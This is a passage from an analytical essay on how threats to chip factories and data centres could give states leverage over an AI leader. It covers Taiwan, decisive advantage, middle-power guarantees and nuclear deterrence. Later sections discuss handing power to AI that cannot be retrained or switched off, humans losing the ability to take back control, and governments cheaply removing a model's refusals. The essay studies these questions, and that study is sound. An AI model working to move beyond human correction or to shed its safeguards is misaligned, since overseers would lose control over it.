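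Thompson's argument works better when China sees an unassailable American AI lead coming than once that lead exists. If the United States already has the lead, its AI runs on installed chips and would keep running if the fabs stopped. China could gain from stopping new chips only if the lead was still incomplete or the United States had to keep adding chips to hold it.

His remedy is to give China more to lose. He would let Huawei and other Chinese firms make chips at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best products, while tightening the ban on selling them chipmaking machines. Fearon's theory partly supports this, because a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. For this reason, European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals make compensating gains. But the chips would also speed up Chinese AI, and Beijing would lose its reason for restraint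 if Washington later stopped the sales.

Several objections weaken the case that China would act early:

Taiwan is above all a political issue, as the Council on Foreign Relations said in 2023, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree that politics will weigh most in Beijing's decision. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the same council in September 2026, adds in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. The political objection is strong against the idea that chips could be China's main motive, but it is weaker on timing, because a government that wants the island anyway could still let the chip supply influence when it acts.

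**Beijing may not expect a sudden breakthrough.** Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Chinese leaders may consider the excitement about AGI overblown, and note that China focuses on applying AI in areas such as robotics. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely behind, let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of it. That strategy depends on American progress, so cutting off the chip supply would defeat its purpose. He adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Beijing also had less reason to panic after July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, which Hsiao reports seemed to narrow a gap that was already a matter of months.

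This may be the best reason to expect restraint, but it depends on beliefs that could change quickly. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that faster progress in American laboratories, further export controls and heated rhetoric could each make Beijing reconsider.

A blockade would badly hurt China's own industries, which also need chips, but China is becoming less dependent on Taiwan for AI chips. Hsiao reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning firms such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign fabs, including TSMC's, to make their advanced chips. She takes this as a sign that the fabs are not why Xi wants Taiwan, and she is probably right. But the ban would also give China one less reason to avoid disrupting them.

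There are also practical reasons for caution. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mention youth unemployment, the property crisis, corruption scandals in the armed forces and the army's lack of recent combat experience. These have little to do with AI, but they could outweigh the pressure to act before the window closes.

### A threat that may work only once

Leverage can also disappear through use. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop, discusses how countries without leading AI companies might protect their access to the best models. They might control critical minerals, offer cheap energy for data centres, or be customers too large to lose. The memo warns that such leverage may be "a depreciating asset", because a country may be able to threaten or use it only once before the other side finds alternatives.

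The memo describes the same reaction to American leverage. After the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main concern abroad was that Washington had a "kill switch" over AI, which strengthened the case in other countries for building their own AI.

A state could use a threat against chip factories more than once. If the leader gave in, it would immediately start building more fabs, but an American fab takes four years or more to reach volume production. During that time, the threatening state would have to weigh each new demand against the risk that the leader would accept the cut-off rather than give in again.

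The threat loses force even if it is saved for later. The leader is already diversifying because of the danger to Taiwan, though it hasn't suffered a cut-off. Suppose the leverage loses 30 per cent of its force each year, even if unused. A state that waits two years would then need a dispute at least twice as important to make up for the loss.

A leader may be more willing to give in to a threat that will soon lose force. If its new fabs open in two years, it knows roughly when the demands must stop. The threatening state should therefore ask for something that keeps its value afterwards, such as an agreement that outlasts the window, but a leader will find that kind of concession the hardest to guarantee.

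### Preparing quietly or in public

A leader can build up its protection quietly. If Beijing does not know that the United States has a reserve of chips, it has no new reason to hurry. In the example above, it might wait for better evidence, believing that a cut-off would still lower the leader's chance of winning by 30 points when the true figure had already fallen to 10. By the time it was sure enough to act, the threat would have lost most of its force.

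But a hidden reserve does not stop Beijing from making the threat. Beijing might expect the threat to succeed, meet a refusal, and then feel obliged to carry it out. In Fearon's theory, the other main cause of war is that governments have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it, so they can misjudge what the other side will accept. The United States could not solve this by announcing a reserve, because a government without one might say the same. It would have to let others see at least part of it.

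Announcing protection years before it exists has the opposite drawback. PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026) reported that the White House and TSMC announced more than a week ahead that Trump would speak at the groundbreaking for the fifth Arizona fab, a plant with no production date. Such events remind Beijing that American dependence will end, but provide little protection before it does.

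Exaggerated announcements, such as Trump's forecast that the United States will have half of the chip market by the end of his term, could add to the pressure on Beijing to act early. If Beijing believed that forecast, it would think the window for threatening chip factories was closing sooner than it is. Hsiao doubts that the new American plants will matter before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, partly because labour and water are short. Beijing can check such forecasts against TSMC's published schedules, which limits the harm.

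Public commitments also have advantages. A threatening state that expects to lose its leverage whatever it does may stop planning around it. In the same collection as Mueller's chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI, when states can badly misjudge one another, and that faster, more open progress could make their expectations more consistent. Miles Brundage takes the opposite view of speed, warning that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its deterrent. For chip production, Brundage's warning applies to the years before the protection is in place, and Kreps's argument for openness is most persuasive afterward.

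A leader would therefore do best to prepare as quietly as it can and reveal the protection when it is ready. It can't hide a fab, but it can more easily hide reserves of processor dies and preparations to move chips between companies in an emergency.

Commercial motives could also make diversification look less like preparation for a conflict. In Stratechery, Thompson argues that companies rarely pay to insure themselves against a war that may never come, and are more likely to support Samsung or Intel because TSMC's caution about building new capacity costs them revenue. Diversification would still be slow. Wei told analysts in January 2026 that TSMC's investment that year would add almost nothing to output in 2026, a little in 2027, and significant capacity only in 2028 and 2029. A threatening state would also care more about how many fabs there were than about why companies had built them.

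The leading country's statements about AI also affect when a rival feels pressure to act. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions that might justify an American race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous, partly because it could trigger a war with China. A government that tells voters AI will bring a decisive advantage, and then celebrates new fabs, gives a rival a reason to act and a deadline.

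Washington could instead try to reduce the fear itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive advantage. The paper concludes that this would be very hard if they were confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and abuse it. It offers more hope for adversaries who are unsure, because measures that reassure them might be enough to avert a preventive conflict. In the example with a 30-point reduction, the United States would only have to keep the threatening state's confidence that the danger was real below 56 per cent.

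## Whether any leverage remains after a decisive advantage

The fifth premise is that if the leader gets through the dangerous years without a preventive conflict and gains a decisive advantage, nobody can then influence it by threatening chip factories. This seems true by definition if a decisive advantage means a lead that overcomes any opposition. But writers use the term for several positions, and in some of them the leader still needs new chips.

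### Reaching, building and holding

The usual source for the term is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls it a decisive strategic advantage. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, a participant sums up the definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, the standard changes over time, because a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since a ruler might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* reflects this by requiring that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely.

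A state might seem to have a decisive advantage after any of three achievements:

- It reaches a capability, such as AI that can design weapons no rival could counter.
- It turns the capability into military or industrial power by building the weapons and factories and learning to use them.
- It holds that power while rivals try to copy it or find a way around it.

The atomic bomb shows how large the gap can be between having a new capability and having a decisive advantage. In 1945 the United States could build atomic bombs but had only a few. In Grace's reading group, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly making more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The American monopoly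 ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

The leader needs new chips only until it reaches a capability. Afterwards, the chips that trained the AI can run it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. He expects the military effect to take longer, with armies that lack superintelligence hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years".

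James Fearon points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that AI might have a brilliant idea for a new weapon, but people would still have to set up factories and make thousands of small decisions before an army could use it. Some new chips would run the AI that does the engineering and directs the work, and others would go into the weapons and machines. Weapons can often use older kinds of chip, of which Taiwan makes a much smaller share. A cut-off in chip supplies would therefore do most harm to the engineering and management, which depend on AI chips.

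Holding power indefinitely takes some new chips, because old ones fail. A leader that only had to replace failed chips could probably do so with fabs at home. It would need many more if its rivals kept adding chips, unless it used its power to stop them.

### Three leaders

If a leader's installed chips run AI good enough to disarm the threatening state, leaving it unable to stop the fabs or strike back, that state's threat to the fabs no longer gives it leverage. The leader can refuse any demand, and a cut-off would cost it money but not its advantage.

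A decisive advantage would weaken the leverage of states without nuclear weapons less than it seems. The United States could already overpower Taiwan or the Netherlands, but both are friendly countries, and seizing a fab would not give Americans the skills of the people who run it. These countries would lose their leverage once AI could do the work of their engineers, even if it could not win wars.

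A leader may instead have AI that could design the means to disarm its opponents, but too few chips to use it on the necessary scale. Suppose that running all the engineering, factories and forces takes ten times the leader's present computing power. If chips grow 2.6-fold a year and software improves 3.5-fold, the leader gets there in just over a year. Without new chips it needs 22 months, so a cut-off delays it by nine or ten months. If it needed only three times its present computing power, the delay would be four to five months. In both examples, software keeps improving at the same pace. If it stopped, a leader that needed ten times its computing power could not reach that level until the cut-off ended.

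The threat to the fabs may therefore still have force against such a leader, because the threatening state could use the extra months to strengthen its own military or seek allies. The threat would weaken by the mid-2030s, when the Arizona plants or an industrial explosion might shorten the delay considerably.

The threat is strongest against a leader with a close rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over countries that have only today's AI, but not over one whose systems are slightly behind. The second case fits 2026 fairly well, since the best Chinese models were only months behind the American ones.

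Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that companies' current cybersecurity cannot stop a state from stealing their models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions other analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Theft would make chips more important, because a thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. If the United States and China had the same AI, America's lead would consist largely of its much bigger stock of chips, and a long cut-off would let China close that gap.

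A cut-off would also help the rival less if the rival depended on the threatened fabs too. A state that wanted to use the race as leverage would therefore do better to withhold chips from only one side. A supplier can do this by refusing to sell to that side, whereas an attack on the fabs would affect everyone who depends on them.

### An advantage without a date

The advantage may also come gradually, with no single moment when the leverage ends. In Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast change in AI's abilities could give one actor a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces even if its productivity rose a thousand-fold.

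His arithmetic applies to a company or research team, but a state starts from a much stronger position. The United States already produces more than a quarter of the world's output. If its economy roughly tripled while the others did not grow, it would produce as much as the rest of the world together. But in a slow transition the others could buy AI, copy it or build their own, and they would have time to adapt their armed forces.

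In a gradual transition, the leader would also have trouble telling whether its advantage was decisive. Fearon notes that nobody can test a plan to disarm a nuclear state in one blow before relying on it. Suppose the leader is 95 per cent sure that its plan would work, and that failure would be 100 times as bad for it as granting the concession the other state wants. If refusing led to a fight, the expected loss from refusing would be five times the loss from giving in. The leader would have to be more than 99 per cent sure of its plan for refusing to be the better choice.

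The leverage would therefore last beyond the point at which the leader could actually overcome all opposition. It would last longest for small demands on matters the weaker state cares about much more than the leader does. A demand that the leader stop developing AI would lose its force much earlier, because by then the leader would have the most to gain from continuing.

### From factories to data centres

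A state that can no longer influence the leader by threatening the fabs might threaten the data centres instead. These hold the installed chips, so losing them would take away the AI that gives the leader its advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to threaten one another like this. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks their argument into three claims and collects the critiques of each.

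The leader can replace lost chips as long as the factories keep delivering, so losing installed chips alone caused little delay in the simulation described earlier. But this depends on fast growth. The next table uses the simple model to compare the two kinds of loss after one year.

| Yearly growth of the installed base | Deliveries stop, no installed chips lost | Half of installed chips lost, deliveries continue | 90% of installed chips lost, deliveries continue |
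|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 38% | 81% | 65% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 75% | 55% |
| 1.3-fold | 77% | 62% | 31% |

*Computing power after one year, as a share of what the leader would otherwise have had.*

At 2.6-fold growth, a leader that lost 90 per cent of its chips would regain its old total in about eight months. At 1.3-fold growth, it would need almost two and a half years. Slower growth therefore strengthens threats against data centres, even though it weakens threats against fabs.

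The table also assumes that the leader has somewhere to put the new chips. A large data centre and its power supply take years to build. If the leader lost many buildings at once, new chips could arrive faster than it could install them.

Iran has already attacked data centres abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three facilities of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), on 1 March 2026 in response to the American military operation Epic Fury. According to Fortune (2026), AWS said late on 2 March that drones had "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery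 because of the physical damage.

Iran's motive is less certain than the damage. Brookings reports that Iranian state media said Iran targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence work. AWS says the drone did not hit that facility directly. Iran may have aimed at it and missed, or may have claimed accidental damage as a success.

The strikes show that a state at war will attack data centres in countries that host them. They are weak evidence about coercion over AI, because Iran was responding to a military campaign, not demanding that the United States slow its AI programme. The facilities also belonged to a general cloud business, and their loss hardly reduced the AI computing power under American control.

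Threatening data centres on the leader's own soil, like threatening the fabs in Arizona, is much riskier than threatening to blockade Taiwan. The threatening state would have to expect retaliation for an attack on American territory, and the leader would know this and have good reason to doubt the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still expect states in an AI race to consider sabotage and even military strikes, because those states may see subjugation by the winner as the alternative. A government that believed this might accept the risk, but probably not over a tariff or a trade dispute.

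Data centres abroad lie between these cases. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, which limits what a threat elsewhere could take away. Companies have a reason to put the chips that answer users' questions near those users but can train models almost anywhere, so the chips abroad may matter more for revenue than for the next generation of AI. This could change, as President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build data centres for the most advanced AI in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that host countries could gain leverage over the United States that would be hard to undo because moving the facilities would cost so much. It compares this, with reservations, to the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips.

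### Turning leverage into something lasting

Weaker states could try to exchange their leverage for guarantees while they still have it. Tom Davidson proposes this for democracies such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in a 2026 essay for the think tank Forethought, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* He expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks the United States might end up with as much as 99 per cent of the world's output. Until then, he argues, the United States needs its allies to beat China, and they should use that need to obtain guarantees.

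Davidson's plan has two stages. In the first, middle powers keep as much economic and military weight as they can, above all by securing access to the best AI. They might build data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access, or buy shares in those companies. They would also need a credible alternative, which means being willing to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China if Washington shut them out. Davidson admits this is far outside what governments would now discuss.

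Access to AI might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. AI creates value only together with other things, such as factories, skilled people and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the gain could go to whoever provides those things.

The United States could take the chips, reach superintelligence and then end its allies' access. For this late stage, Davidson suggests "kill switches" that would let allies disable American data centres if Washington broke the deal. This would replace a threat to future chips, which weakens as the leader's installed base grows, with a threat to the chips the leader already has.

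*Demonstrating Restraint* proposes a milder version, in which the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The paper notes that a leader with powerful AI might take them back by force, though it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its victim.

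A fixed number of chips abroad would also lose importance quickly. If 30 per cent of the leader's chips were abroad, its installed base grew 2.6-fold a year, and it installed all new chips at home, the share abroad would fall to about 12 per cent after one year and 4 per cent after two. A durable agreement would have to specify a share of the installed base and would need enforcing every year, while the leader had less and less reason to comply.

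In the second stage, middle powers would use their leverage to demand that the United States build superintelligence that refuses to subjugate other countries. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, but its AI would not help it attack allies or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson thinks either stage could succeed alone. He wants middle powers to start pressing for the second stage now, because their leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead. They could begin by asking to see the rules that developers write for the AI the American government uses, and by arguing that military AI should obey international law.

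Davidson raises serious doubts about this himself. For the promise to bind, the United States would have to be unable to break it even if it retrained the AI, switched it off, built a stronger one or sent its army to destroy the data centres. That would mean permanently handing political and military power to AI, which Americans might find insane. Other countries would also struggle to verify that the promise was binding, because besides inspecting the AI, they would have to judge whether people and other AI systems together could overpower it. He compares this to working out "who would win this civil war". He expects a gradual handover with no clear point after which humans could no longer take back control.

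*Demonstrating Restraint* identifies further gaps. Developers do not yet know how to make AI refuse certain requests reliably, and a government with access to a model can cheaply remove its refusals. The United States could keep a second system secret. An AI that refused to attack other countries might still help build a successor that did not refuse, or invent technologies that the army could use without it. According to the paper, the United States is very unlikely to accept such strong constraints today.

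A time limit would make the proposal less drastic. In an edited version of his essay, Davidson suggests that the AI might refuse to help crush a middle power only for the next two years. Those two years might cover a phase in which AI improves its own software on existing chips, when a threat to the chip supply has the least effect. Afterwards the leader would want many more chips to expand its industry, so the suppliers would regain some leverage if the leader had not yet learned to make the chips itself.

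One reader of the first version raised two other objections. The reader feared that encouraging middle powers to play the United States and China against each other would cause chaos during an already dangerous period. The reader also could not see how a handover to AI could come early enough to reassure weaker countries and late enough not to be reckless. This is a strong objection to a permanent handover, because those countries need the guarantee before anyone has had time to learn whether the AI deserves such trust.

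Middle powers could also use their leverage to prevent superintelligence. In a LessWrong post, eva b presents a plan for them to do this through a binding agreement, which would not need the superpowers' cooperation at first. The post calls the alternative a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country sides with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. Davidson's guarantees are meant to make that wager safer. They require the leader to accept limits on itself while it still needs its allies, and it needs them most while it has a close rival.

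### Retaliation that needs no chips

A state with nuclear weapons has leverage that does not depend on the chip supply. However many chips the leader owns, it must expect to lose cities if it tries to conquer such a state. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet is fairly safe from invasion because of its arsenal. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

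Nuclear leverage is mostly defensive. A nuclear state can make the leader hesitate to invade, but it could hardly force the leader to share its AI, because a threat to start a nuclear war over access to software would not be believable. It would need other leverage to get anything beyond its own survival.

Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would give an advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani agreed that a state whose AI undermined nuclear deterrence could threaten and dominate its adversaries as no other state could. They think it is an open question whether AI will make this possible.

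In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a lead in AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. He argues that cost, not physics, has prevented any country from being able to disarm another. Defending against a missile has cost far more than building one, so the weaker side could always restore the balance cheaply. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI will do most of the engineering work and cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold for the country that is ahead in AI. That country could then build new surveillance and defence systems faster than its rival could respond.

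Pimpale's numbers support a weaker conclusion. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost a hundredfold to $100,000. The tenfold cut he forecasts would bring it only to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even a tenfold cut is ambitious. Research and overheads make up roughly half of spending at one of the two space companies he uses as models for the industry, and 70 per cent at the other. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall two- to threefold. The rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing, which Pimpale does expect, especially for military products with heavy paperwork.

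Fearon doubts that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. To do so, a leader would need either a strike that destroyed every weapon or an almost perfect defence. Both depend on thousands of steps going right the first time, and even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The other side would also respond by changing and hiding its forces. Fearon concedes he would have no answer to AI that could control people's minds, but he thinks nuclear weapons might not be one of the five biggest problems in that case.

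Fearon's argument is stronger for a country with a large, well-protected arsenal, because an attack fails if even a few weapons survive. Pimpale's argument is more worrying for a country with a small arsenal that it cannot afford to expand. Both think pursuing a decisive advantage is dangerous. Fearon warns of costly arms races, and Pimpale expects governments that fear for their deterrent to allow less time for decisions and to target the other side's chip industry.

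Pimpale adds that such interference with a rival's AI works only early, because once the lead is large, the decisive AI already exists. This argument fits a leader that already has enough chips installed, but it fits less well with his own scenario, in which the leader must still build enormous systems after its AI is ready and may need more chips to do so.

If Fearon is right, the leader cannot safely disarm a nuclear state, so that state's threats against the fabs keep some force for as long as the leader needs new chips. But the countries the leader most depends on for chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, have no nuclear weapons of their own.
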